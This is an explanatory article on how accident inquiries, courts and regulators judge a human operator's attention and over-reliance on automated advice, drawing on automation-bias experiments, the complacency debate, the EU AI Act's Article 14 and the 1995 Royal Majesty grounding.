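# Judging operator attention and over-reliance after AI-assisted decisions cause harm

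## What has to be found out after a person relied on, or rejected, automated advice?

In many decisions that can injure people, a machine now produces a warning, a classification or a recommendation, and a person acts on it or sets it aside. That person, called the operator here, may be a driver, a pilot, a clinician or a reviewer at a desk. Automated advice is any output the operator may act on, including silence if the operator takes it to mean that all is well. When such a decision ends in harm, accident investigators, employers and courts try to establish what the operator did with the advice and whether that was reasonable.

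In an invented case, a freight company uses software to label consignments as dangerous or ordinary goods, and a reviewer has to approve each label before loading. One afternoon the software labels a pallet of damaged lithium batteries "ordinary". The reviewer opens the record and approves it eleven seconds later. That night the pallet catches fire in a warehouse and the smoke kills a guard.

The approval was wrong, and the computer log shows who gave it. An inquiry that stops there has learned very little. It still needs separate answers to four questions:

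1. Was the operator attentive? Attentiveness means that the operator was taking in the information the task required at the time it mattered. Eyes on the screen are evidence of this, not proof.
2. Was the problem detectable? That depends on whether an attentive operator in the same position could have noticed it in time to act.
3. Was the reliance reasonable, given what the operator could have known that afternoon?
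4. Did the advice change the decision, or would the reviewer have approved the pallet with no label at all?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A reviewer may not have been paying attention, but if nothing in the record would have revealed the batteries, the inattention did not contribute to the fire. Or the reviewer may have trusted the software far too much without affecting the outcome, because anyone would have made the same decision from the paperwork alone.

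### The grid of advice and response

Such events can first be sorted by whether the advice was right and whether the operator followed it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often each of the four combinations occurred. The researchers showed 240 people sixteen used-car listings each, along with an AI system's verdict on whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers picked listings so that the AI was right exactly three times in four. The percentages below are shares of all 3,840 decisions.

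| | Operator followed the advice | Operator rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | Correct acceptance (54.2%) | Wrongful dismissal (20.8%) |
| Advice was wrong | Commission error or omission error (15.3%) | Correct override (9.7%) |

A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. The car-price system always gave a verdict, so every error in its lower left cell is a commission error. In the freight office, the classification depends on how the designers built the screen. The software labelled the pallet "ordinary", so approving it was a commission error. If the software had marked only dangerous pallets and left this one blank, the same approval would have been an omission error. Wrongful dismissal here means rejecting advice that was right.

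In the experiment, 68% of rejections were of correct advice, mostly because the advice was usually right rather than because participants were stubborn. When advice is right 75% of the time, 75% of the advice a person rejects at random will be correct, so the participants did a little better than chance. Anyone counting an operator's past overrides needs to know how often the system was right before drawing conclusions from the count.

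A cell in the grid is also not a judgment of the operator, though laboratory researchers often treat it as one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, gives the usual definitions: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These definitions are convenient in an experiment, where the researcher knows the correct answers, but using them in an inquiry would mean faulting every reviewer who approved a bad label, however carefully the reviewer had checked it. An inquiry needs definitions based on what the operator could have known. Over-reliance is then depending on the advice with less checking than the situation called for, and under-reliance is discounting or dismissing advice that the operator had sufficient reason to act on. The corresponding older terms, from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans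 and Automation*, are misuse and disuse.

Automation bias is a tendency to give automated output more weight than other available evidence warrants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the tendency has persisted with AI tools, including those used in medical diagnostics, and its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far users have to account for their decisions. Because a tendency shows only over many decisions, one bad approval cannot establish it, and an investigator who labels a single error "automation bias" has not explained why it happened.

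*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) shows what it takes to demonstrate the bias. The experiment gave 120 medical students nine simulated patients each, and every case included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. In some cases, software warned of the unsafe medicine. In others, it missed that medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest, the students knew they had no checking software. They missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of cases without software and in 77.8% when the software failed to flag it. False alarms led them to withhold a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without software.

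The differences between those figures are the evidence of bias. The 49.1% is just as important, because it shows how often the students erred without any advice. Missing a problem that the software also failed to flag therefore does not by itself show reliance. Students also made the opposite error. In 8.3% of the cases where the software worked properly, they overrode a correct alert and prescribed the unsafe medicine. Lyell and colleagues count these as omission errors, since the students failed to act on a real danger, but in the grid above they are wrongful dismissals. The participants were students, few of whom had any training in such systems, so the percentages cannot be assumed to hold on a hospital ward.

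### One approval, several explanations

Suppose the freight company's log stays exactly as it is: record opened, eleven seconds, approved. Quite different histories fit it.

The reviewer may have been inattentive, clicking without looking while reading a message on a phone. Or the reviewer may have read the whole record, seen the word "batteries", and concluded that these must be an exempt type because the software had been right for months. In that case the reviewer was paying attention but misplaced their trust in the software. The reviewer may also have wanted to open the safety sheet but had no time, because four hundred records had to clear before the evening truck left. Or the shipper may have declared the pallet as phone cases in documents that all agreed, so that nobody at that desk could have caught the error. A ban on phones would help only in the first of these cases.

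An operator may have paid attention and still trusted the wrong advice. Outsiders find this explanation the hardest to believe, but there is good evidence for it. The students in the prescribing experiment were told beforehand that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should double-check them, and they could open a standard drug reference from the alert itself. They could have detected the false alarms, but most followed them anyway. Some no doubt skipped the check. But Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people made commission errors after viewing all the information that would have exposed the mistake, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

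The design of a display can increase such trust. In the car-price experiment, some participants saw two extra verdicts beside the overall one, one based on the photographs alone and the other on the technical specifications. These participants followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The shift appeared when the two extra verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the listings so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right, but participants still took it as confirmation.

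Time pressure is weak evidence of over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, reports that hurried people depended more on automation in some studies and less in others. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complicated cases measurably changed the bias. A queue of four hundred records is good evidence that checking was difficult, but an inquiry needs more than that to conclude that the reviewer believed the software and over-relied on it.

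### Behaviour, state and outcome

These histories differ in what the reviewer was thinking, which the log does not record. It helps to distinguish the operator's behaviour, the operator's state and the outcome. Behaviour is what the operator did, such as opening the record and approving it after eleven seconds. State is what the operator noticed and believed at the time. The outcome is the fire and the death. Logs, cameras and witnesses can capture behaviour, and the outcome leaves physical traces. No instrument records beliefs, so investigators always have to infer the operator's state from the behaviour, what was on the screen, how comparable people act, and what the operator tells them afterwards. Using the operator's account also requires inference, because the operator now knows about the fire and may have a good deal to lose.

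Following automated advice does not show that the operator trusted it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that trust shapes a person's intention to rely on a system, but people also rely on systems to save time or lighten their work. A reviewer who thinks the software is mediocre might still approve its labels all day to avoid staying until midnight.

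Time spent on a record doesn't directly show a person's mental state either. In the car-price experiment, participants had to keep each listing on the screen for at least twenty seconds before they could go on. They still followed the advice in about 61% of the cases where it was wrong. Some may have studied the photographs and honestly agreed with the AI, and others may have waited for the button to work, but the timer reading would be the same for both.

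Researchers get closer to an answer by asking for the decision twice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a method in which a person judges the case alone, sees the advice, and then judges again. If the first judgement was right and the person switched to match wrong advice, the advice caused the error. If the first judgement already agreed with the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on it. Ordinary workplaces seldom ask for that first judgement. The freight reviewer saw the label and the record together, so the log contains no direct answer to the fourth question, whether the label changed anything.

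### Kinds of inquiry

Several bodies may put the four questions to the same reviewer for different purposes. A safety investigation aims to prevent the next accident. Aviation has the clearest rule on this, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil flying. The annex, as reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes prevention the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. A British order of 2000 adopts the same rule under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*. Proceedings about blame may still follow, but the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, requires them to be separate. A disciplinary inquiry examines whether the operator broke a rule or fell below the standard of the job, and what the employer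 or licensing body should do about it. A criminal court decides whether the operator committed an offence, and a civil court decides who must pay for the harm.

They also need different amounts of proof. In common-law countries, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Disciplinary bodies commonly use a standard close to the civil one. Safety investigators have no such burden of proof. They can name a probable cause or a factor that may have contributed, because a recommendation to redesign a screen punishes nobody if the factor turns out to be minor. The eleven seconds in the log might therefore be enough for a safety recommendation, arguable in a civil suit and far too little for a prosecution.

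What operators will say depends on the purpose of the inquiry. An admission such as "I stopped reading the labels in March" may be the most useful thing a safety investigator hears, but it could be ruinous in court. Operators whose jobs are at stake have reason to stress that they followed procedure, and a suspect's lawyer will often advise saying nothing. The article *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* links investigators' ability to review crucial evidence to their independence and the no-blame purpose of their work. It is difficult to measure how much more candid operators are under no-blame protection, because nobody can count what they keep back.

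U.S. law enforces this separation. The U.S. Code bars every part of an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, from evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. If a court admits a cockpit recording that the board has not made public, the court must keep it under seal. CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court* describes *Davis v. Cessna*, in which an Arizona appeal court reversed a verdict because the jury had heard the board's conclusion that the pilot was at fault. The bar does not cover the investigators' factual reports, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows in court. A jury can therefore learn from them what a pilot did, but must decide for itself why the pilot did it.

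The people whose state of mind is in question may have little part in the safety investigation. In AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, a lawyer complains that pilots and their families rarely become parties to NTSB investigations, while the makers of airframes and engines get access and routinely comment on the final report. AOPA is a pilots' association and has an interest in the point. The imbalance still matters for judging reliance, because a manufacturer can argue during the investigation that its equipment worked as designed, while the pilot who could explain what the equipment seemed to be doing may not see the evidence until the investigation has closed.

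## By what standard is reliance on a machine excessive?

If over-reliance means checking less than the situation called for, an inquiry first has to decide how much checking was needed. Inquiries often skip this step and conclude that an operator who missed the problem cannot have been checking enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed signal does not show complacency, the usual word for monitoring a machine too little.

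### Why even an ideal monitor misses faults

An operator who watches several instruments can look at only one at a time, so checking one takes time away from the others. If an instrument almost never shows a fault, the best possible operator would check it only occasionally and would miss some of the faults that occur between checks.

An operator who divides attention ideally can still miss most faults. Suppose that the best schedule is to check a reliable gauge every ten minutes, because the other instruments need the rest of the time, and that a fault on this gauge is visible for two minutes before it does damage. If faults begin at random moments, an operator who follows this schedule catches one in five. An operator who is asleep catches none, but an investigator who knows only that one fault was missed cannot tell which operator was on duty.

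Moray and Inagaki concluded that a person is complacent only if they sample a source of information less often than is optimal. Sampling too often is also an error, which Moray called scepticism, because it takes attention away from other tasks. Moray and Inagaki also wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

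Their standard requires knowing how often the operator looked and how often the operator should have looked. Eye trackers and computer logs can sometimes supply the first figure, but the second has to come from a model. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency* presents one for a simulated flight in which one of several tasks ran automatically. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When the researchers applied it to data from earlier experiments, people with constantly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty than necessary, which is consistent with complacency. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, and the researchers took this as evidence against complacency as the cause.

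The optimal strategy in that model was also the same however reliable the automation was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reliable source should be checked less often. The optimum evidently depends on the penalties a modeller assigns to checking and to missing a fault, so two competent experts could hold the same operator to different standards. A party that accuses someone of complacency should at least have to present the model it is relying on.

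### Counting what the operator opened

Sampling rates suit a person watching gauges, but an operator who receives a recommendation has to find out whether that recommendation is right. The useful measure for this task is which pieces of evidence the operator consulted. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment that measured this directly.

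They had 24 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft, and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could verify the diagnosis from tank levels, flow rates and similar readings, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds. The log therefore showed every reading that a student had called up. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need in order to verify it, and then calculated a verification score:

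verification score = relevant readings opened ÷ all relevant readings

A score of 0 means the student accepted the diagnosis without any check, and 1 means the student opened everything relevant. The average was about 0.6. The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly. It gave a wrong diagnosis on the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who caught the error had averaged 0.89 over the first nine faults, and those who missed it had averaged 0.49.

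Bahner and colleagues measured those averages when the advice was correct. For an investigator, a record of how thoroughly an operator checked ordinary cases, before anyone had a reason to look closely, may be better evidence of over-reliance than the one decision that ended in harm. Using that record also avoids the circularity that Moray and Inagaki objected to, because the evidence of poor checking doesn't depend on the miss.

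However, a high score does not guarantee a right decision. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis (only three or four people) had first opened every reading needed to refute it.

The experiment also shows that "trusting the system" is too coarse a description. During training, half of the students met two faults that the aid failed to announce, while the other half were only told that such failures could happen. The first time the aid failed to announce a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it, compared with 18% of those with experience. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%. A general warning in a manual therefore seems to count for much less than experiencing one failure. Experiencing missed alarms did not make students more careful with the aid's diagnoses, however. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment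 by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which students met false diagnoses in training instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but watched the system no more closely when the aid gave no alarm. An inquiry should therefore establish which function the operator relied on and which of its failures that operator had experienced.

One null result weakly supports Moray and Inagaki. The students who missed the first silent failure had not been checking less than those who caught it, by either of the experiment's measures. But with only 23 people, a real difference could easily go undetected.

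The verification score is also limited because it measures the distance from complete checking, which may be more than a situation calls for. The students also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times, so every check took time from those tasks. Whether 0.6 was too low depends on how much a check interfered with the other tasks and how much loss it could prevent.

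### When a check is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a way to put those two things on one scale. An operator should check a piece of advice when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the advice is wrong, d the probability that a check would catch the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of checking. The left side is the expected loss that a check would prevent.

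This formula resembles one that the American judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Hand's test was whether the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the injury multiplied by its gravity. The version here adds d because a check that would not have revealed the problem would not have helped prevent the injury.

Suppose that, for the freight reviewer in the invented case, checking the safety sheet catches 60% of wrong labels, a wrong label costs 10,000 on average, and a check costs 20 in staff time and delay. If the software is wrong once in a hundred labels, a check prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 60, and the reviewer should make it. If the software is wrong once in a thousand labels, a check prevents an expected loss of only 6, which is less than it costs. Skipping it is then not over-reliance, even if the label turns out to be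 wrong and the pallet catches fire. A check breaks even at an error rate of one in 300.

| Situation | p | p × d × L | Cost of check | Is skipping it over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrong once in 100 labels | 1% | 60 | 20 | Yes |
| Software wrong once in 1,000 labels | 0.1% | 6 | 20 | No |
| Wrong once in 1,000 overall, but the record mentions batteries | 5% | 300 | 20 | Yes |
| Wrong once in 1,000, with the safety sheet on the same screen | 0.1% | 6 | 2 | Yes |

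The third row matters most in practice. The relevant p is the probability that *this* advice is wrong, given what the operator can see, so a machine's excellent overall record does not excuse an operator who has a plain warning in view. If the label "ordinary" is wrong for 5% of the records that contain the word "batteries", a reviewer who saw the word should have opened the sheet. Never noticing the word is a failure of attention rather than over-reliance.

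A result of 6 against 20 does not justify skipping every check, because occasional checks also show whether the error rate is still what everyone believes it to be. That rate can change when the software or the goods change. A reviewer who spot-checks one label in fifty behaves much like Moray and Inagaki's ideal monitor, and will miss most of the errors.

Inagaki and Itoh (2013), writing on driver assistance systems, make a distinction that fits this test well. They use overtrust to describe how the driver diagnoses the situation, and overreliance to describe the action the driver then selects. Either can occur without the other. A reviewer may overtrust the software by believing it infallible, and still be right to skip a check that was not worth making. A reviewer without much faith in the software may still over-rely on it by approving its labels unread to get home. Inagaki and Itoh also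 include the time allowed for human intervention among the factors that affect overreliance. In the formula, this time affects d. If a check takes four seconds and the driver has two, d is zero.

### What the test leaves out

Operators seldom know p. Nobody tells the freight reviewer which of last month's labels were wrong, and an approved label that caused no fire may still have been wrong. A long run without incident is also weaker evidence than it feels. A common statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n (with 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below one in 300, the reviewer would need about 900 verified labels, all of them correct. Few workplaces give their operators such figures. An inquiry should therefore ask what error rate a person in that position had grounds to believe in. The employer or the maker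 of the software will often have had much better grounds for estimating it.

Investigators can also get L wrong through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. L is the average loss over everything that might follow from a wrong label, most of it minor. Suppose a wrong label leads to a fatal fire once in 5,000 cases and the inquiry values a death at 10 million. That adds 2,000 to L, and at an error rate of one in a thousand the benefit of a check rises from 6 to 7.2. An investigator who instead enters the full 10 million, because a guard died, gets a benefit of 6,000 and will condemn every reviewer who ever skipped a check.

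The employer mostly determines the cost of checking. The reviewer did not choose to have four hundred records in the queue or the safety sheet three screens away. The reviewer in the second row of the table acted reasonably because checking cost 20, but the employer who could have cut that cost to 2 with a better screen, and did not, may not have the same defence. If the test were applied only to operators, nobody in a badly designed workplace would be found at fault.

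Checking can also do harm, because it sometimes leads an operator to reject good advice. If that happens in 2% of checks and costs 500 each time, it adds an average of about 10 to the cost of each check, and the error rate at which checking breaks even rises from one in 300 to roughly one in 200.

The test may not apply. If a written procedure or a statute requires the reviewer to open the safety sheet for every pallet, failing to open it is a breach at any value of p. This makes some sense, because whoever wrote the rule may have known of dangers the reviewer could not see, and operators who work out their own exceptions will tend to do so in their own favour. A disciplinary panel can stop at the breach, but a safety investigator still has to ask whether the rule was worth following, since people will go on breaking a rule whose burden outweighs its benefit.

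### The dispute over "complacency"

Some researchers would drop the word "complacency" altogether. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), called it a folk model, meaning an everyday notion presented as a scientific concept. They argued that the word replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into anything measurable. They also argued that no observation could refute a claim of complacency, because whatever the operator failed to do counts as an instance of it, and that people stretch the concept to cover situations it was not designed for.

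Gareth Lock, cited by Aerossurance, observes that the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme that investigators use to code the causes of accidents, lists complacency among adverse mental states without defining it. In a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and incidents to track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, occurring in 75% of them. In one near miss, at Bessacarr in 2015, a team had walked back from a work site along a line with trains running, without trouble, and did the same again after lunch. All of them agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. No automation was involved, but here too the word adds nothing to the statement that the walk had gone well before lunch. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose proposal the rail investigators considered, would instead ask whether the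 people failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it, which are problems with different remedies.

The label "overreliance" in collections of AI incidents is open to the same complaint. The AI Incident Database has tagged its entries using the risk taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has a category called "overreliance and unsafe use". The category covers both emotional dependence on chatbots and misplaced trust in a critical decision, and people can apply it without establishing how much checking was due. A count of these tags therefore shows how often people thought the label fitted, not how often operators relied on a machine more than they should have.

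Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the critics in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation separately from the performance these constructs are meant to explain, and that the constructs yield predictions experiments could contradict. Complacency is part of this argument because it is linked to trust. Calling a person complacent explains something if researchers can show that the person looked at the automated task less than others did, and that people who look less then miss more failures.

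This reply seems right for the laboratory results. The verification scores of 0.89 and 0.49 came from behaviour recorded before the error, and a different result would have counted against the idea. The rail classifications have no such independent evidence, so Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies to them. The word is meaningful when it is based on a measurement against a stated standard, but not when the miss is the only evidence for it.

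The laboratory results are also hard to use against an individual. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Nor do training or instructions prevent automation bias. A busy person who gives less attention to the automated task may be dividing attention sensibly, so their monitoring still has to be compared with Moray and Inagaki's optimum. If trained experts throughout a field show the same lapse, it is poor evidence that one operator was worse than the rest.

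### Weighing advice and telling good advice from bad

An operator can misjudge automated advice in two ways that look identical in a log. The operator can give the advice more or less weight than its track record deserves, or give it about the right weight overall but fail to tell which pieces of it are bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) separates the two by comparing people's results with those of two imaginary rational decision-makers. Both have the same information as the people, but the second must also follow the advice exactly as often as the people did. The difference between the two decision-makers' results is the loss from relying on the advice at the wrong rate. The difference between the second decision-maker's results and the people's is the loss from not telling good advice from bad.

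The car-price experiment of Mishra and colleagues roughly illustrates this. Participants followed the AI in 69.5% of decisions and judged the price correctly in 63.9%. Someone who followed the AI equally often but could spot every bad verdict would accept only correct verdicts (69.5% of decisions) and reject all the wrong ones (25%), and so would be right 94.5% of the time. By this reckoning, 5.5 percentage points of the participants' shortfall from perfect accuracy come from following the AI at the wrong rate, and 30.6 from failing to tell good verdicts from bad. The second figure includes errors that no participant could have avoided, because nobody could spot every bad verdict from photographs and specifications. It would be lower under Guo and colleagues' own benchmark, which allows only for what the available information can reveal.

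In the same data, most of the AI verdicts that participants rejected were right. If accepting a wrong verdict and rejecting a right one are equally bad, participants would have done better by accepting every verdict, scoring 75% instead of 63.9%. A researcher who counts only accepted wrong advice would report over-reliance, but as a group the participants relied on the AI too little, given their ability to judge its advice.

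An inquiry should not hold individual operators to the rational benchmark. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, compared people who had an automated aid with a statistically optimal user of it. The aid improved their judgements, but they remained far below the optimum whatever format its advice took, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. If practically everyone falls short of a standard, doing so does not show that one operator was careless. It is fairer to compare the operator with similar people and use the optimum to judge equipment and procedures. These measures also require many decisions, so they cannot show how much bad weighting or poor discrimination contributed to a single approval.

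### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes safety components of regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under paragraph 4(b), providers must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first norm of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

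The provision does not specify how much checking is required. It also addresses the provider, the company that develops the system, although the deployer, the organisation that uses it, controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload, training and the working environment. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the article can plausibly be read as also requiring deployers to enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes. They also warn that providers may design systems that push overseers to reject too much, since the Act does not mention a bias towards rejection.

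Laux and Ruschemeier expect a breach of Article 14(4)(b) to be hard to prove, because awareness is an internal state. A provider could reply that it only had to make awareness possible, perhaps with a paragraph in the instructions. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they suggest that the occurrence of automation bias might itself be evidence that the measures failed. Someone would then have to prove the bias, but a legal case usually concerns only one or a few failures, which is not enough to show a tendency. An experimental re-enactment of the workplace would probably cost too much, and no standard test for the bias exists.

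In some fields, people don't agree on which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring. A provider declares its system fair as long as each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75% and the output fails the provider's own test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU non-discrimination law does not bind anyone to the provider's figure. If the overseer lets the result stand, a court cannot easily tell whether the decision came from automation bias or a defensible judgement.

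That leaves expert testimony, which they consider the only viable route for now. Experts would review the warnings that overseers received, the records that the Act requires, and the time stamps of decisions, which may show signs of inattention. Even so, a record of an eleven-second review only limits how much the reviewer could have read, and does not show how much the reviewer needed to read.

The Act may help more with the missing p. The technical documentation it requires must state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for specific groups of people, so an inquiry could compare the operator's checking with a published error rate, if that figure had reached the operator. A finding against the provider would still not settle the operator's case, because an overseer can check everything despite useless warnings, and excellent warnings don't stop an overseer from approving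 four hundred records unread.

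## How is a crew's attention reconstructed in aircraft and ship accidents?

Airliner cockpits and ships' bridges seldom have a camera aimed at the operator's eyes. After an accident, investigators have to work out what the crew was taking in from equipment records, recorded speech, charts and testimony. The work usually has four steps:

1. Put all the records on one timeline, using events that appear in more than one of them to correct for clocks that disagree.
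2. List the cues that the crew could have seen or heard at each moment, and from where.
3. Write down what an attentive crew would have done about each cue, such as changing a setting, making a spoken callout or checking a second instrument.
4. Look for those actions in the records, and count a missing one as evidence only if the records would have captured it.

How strongly a missing callout suggests inattention depends on how often attentive crews make that callout. Suppose that attentive crews make it on 95% of approaches and inattentive crews on 20%. Silence on the recording is then 16 times as likely from an inattentive crew (80% against 5%). If attentive crews at the same airline skip the callout half the time, silence is only 1.6 times as likely from an inattentive crew (80% against 50%). Investigators therefore need to know how crews behave on flights where nothing goes wrong. If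 the microphone would not have picked up the callout, its absence from the recording is not evidence of inattention.

A real silence can also have several causes. Ziakkas, Henneberry and Lekea (2025), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Transport Accident Investigations*, note that a quiet junior officer may be deferring to a senior one rather than agreeing. They also describe lining up voice recordings with flight data to find moments when an alert tone drowned out a quiet challenge. The paper gives no figures for how often this happens, but an investigator who mistakes an unheard challenge for silence will blame the wrong person.

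### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. No one was injured. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lists the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge system first in its statement of probable cause.

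The antenna cable for the ship's GPS receiver ran exposed across the roof of the bridge, and about 52 minutes after departure it came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using heading and speed. The autopilot used these estimates as if they were satellite positions. Its map showed the ship exactly on the planned track, while wind and current pushed the actual ship to the west-southwest.

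No instrument was designed to record this failure, so investigators dated it from the bell logger, which printed engine and propeller settings along with the course and speed supplied by the GPS. At 12:52 on 9 June, soon after departure, the logger began alternating between courses of 197° and 000° at a constant speed of 12.7 knots, although the ship was steering about 336°. The readings briefly recovered, then stayed wrong from 13:11 onward. The ship grounded at 22:25 the next day, about 33½ hours after the first failure. The board's figure of "more than 34 hours" fits the length of the whole voyage.

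The receiver did warn of the failure, with a one-second chirp and then the letters SOL and DR, which meant that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the letters were small, the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had never connected its external alarm. The autopilot had a much louder alarm, which was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the failure, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

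The officers had reason to expect obvious signs of a GPS failure, because they had often seen the GPS lose its signal for a few minutes. When that happened, the map jumped about and the loud alarm usually sounded. They seem to have taken the lack of such signs to mean that nothing was wrong, which makes this an omission error. The board thought they probably did not know that the alarm could miss some failures, but still considered it inappropriate to depend on the alarm alone.

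The master required his officers to plot the ship's position every hour, and they did. They read the coordinates for each plot off the GPS receiver, so they looked at the display showing SOL and DR about thirty times. All of them testified that they had not seen the letters. The crew noticed them immediately after the grounding, and later tests confirmed that the display worked. This is a clear example of people looking at a display without taking in what it shows. The plotting also failed to check the GPS, though it appeared to, because it only compared the GPS with itself.

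The Loran-C, a receiver that fixes a position from radio stations on land, offered a real check on the GPS. Company rules did not require the officers to compare the two or to write down the Loran-C readings, so the lack of written comparisons did not prove that the officers had made none. Two of the three officers testified that they had compared the positions. The chief officer recalled that at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last afternoon the Loran-C had put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position.

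The board still concluded, without relying on an empty logbook, that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers. The Loran-C showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and there was no evidence of an earlier malfunction, so an officer who compared the receivers regularly should have found a large discrepancy. At the voyage's average rate of drift, the gap at 17:00 would have been about 14 miles, to the west rather than the southeast. This inference is strong but not certain, because no record exists of what the Loran-C displayed that afternoon.

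More cues appeared during the last watches, and some are much more useful than others. The BA and BB buoys in the table are the first two a northbound ship reaches in the Boston lanes.

| Time on 10 June | Cue | Response | Value as evidence of over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | Radar target close to where the BA buoy should be | The chief officer assumed it was the buoy without seeing it | Limited: another buoy happened to be at the expected time, distance and bearing |
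| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights not normally visible from the lanes | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing | Considerable |
| 20:42 | Fishing vessel radios a cruise ship at the true position | No reply | None: the message sounded routine and gave a position 17 miles from where he believed the ship was |
| About 21:45 | The BB buoy has not appeared | The second officer told the master that he had seen it | Very strong |
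| About 21:45 onwards | Shallow water under the keel | None; the depth alarm was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 | None about noticing an alarm, since none sounded |
| After 22:10 | Lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing | Considerable |

The missing buoy is strong evidence because the second officer explained it himself. He testified that he had not seen it but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. He had therefore noticed the buoy's absence and used the GPS to explain it away. On this point he was attentive, but he gave the GPS too much weight against the missing buoy.

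### Why repeated missed checks count for more

A crew member can miss a cue for many reasons. The chief officer had the setting sun in his eyes when he tried to see the BA buoy, but in another case the reason might be a telephone call or a bad night's sleep. Even Moray and Inagaki's ideal monitor misses events that occur between looks.

Explanations such as glare or tiredness don't extend well to a whole voyage. The officers worked four hours on and eight off, so nine watches, three for each man, fell wholly or partly between the cable failure and the grounding. A comparison in the first hour or two would probably have looked normal, because the drift averaged half a mile an hour and the GPS and Loran-C could differ by up to a mile near Bermuda anyway. At each of the remaining hourly plots, about thirty in all, a glance at the Loran-C should have revealed a problem. Glare or tiredness would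 have had to prevent that check every time, for three people who slept at different times. A shared belief that the GPS needed no checking is a far simpler explanation.

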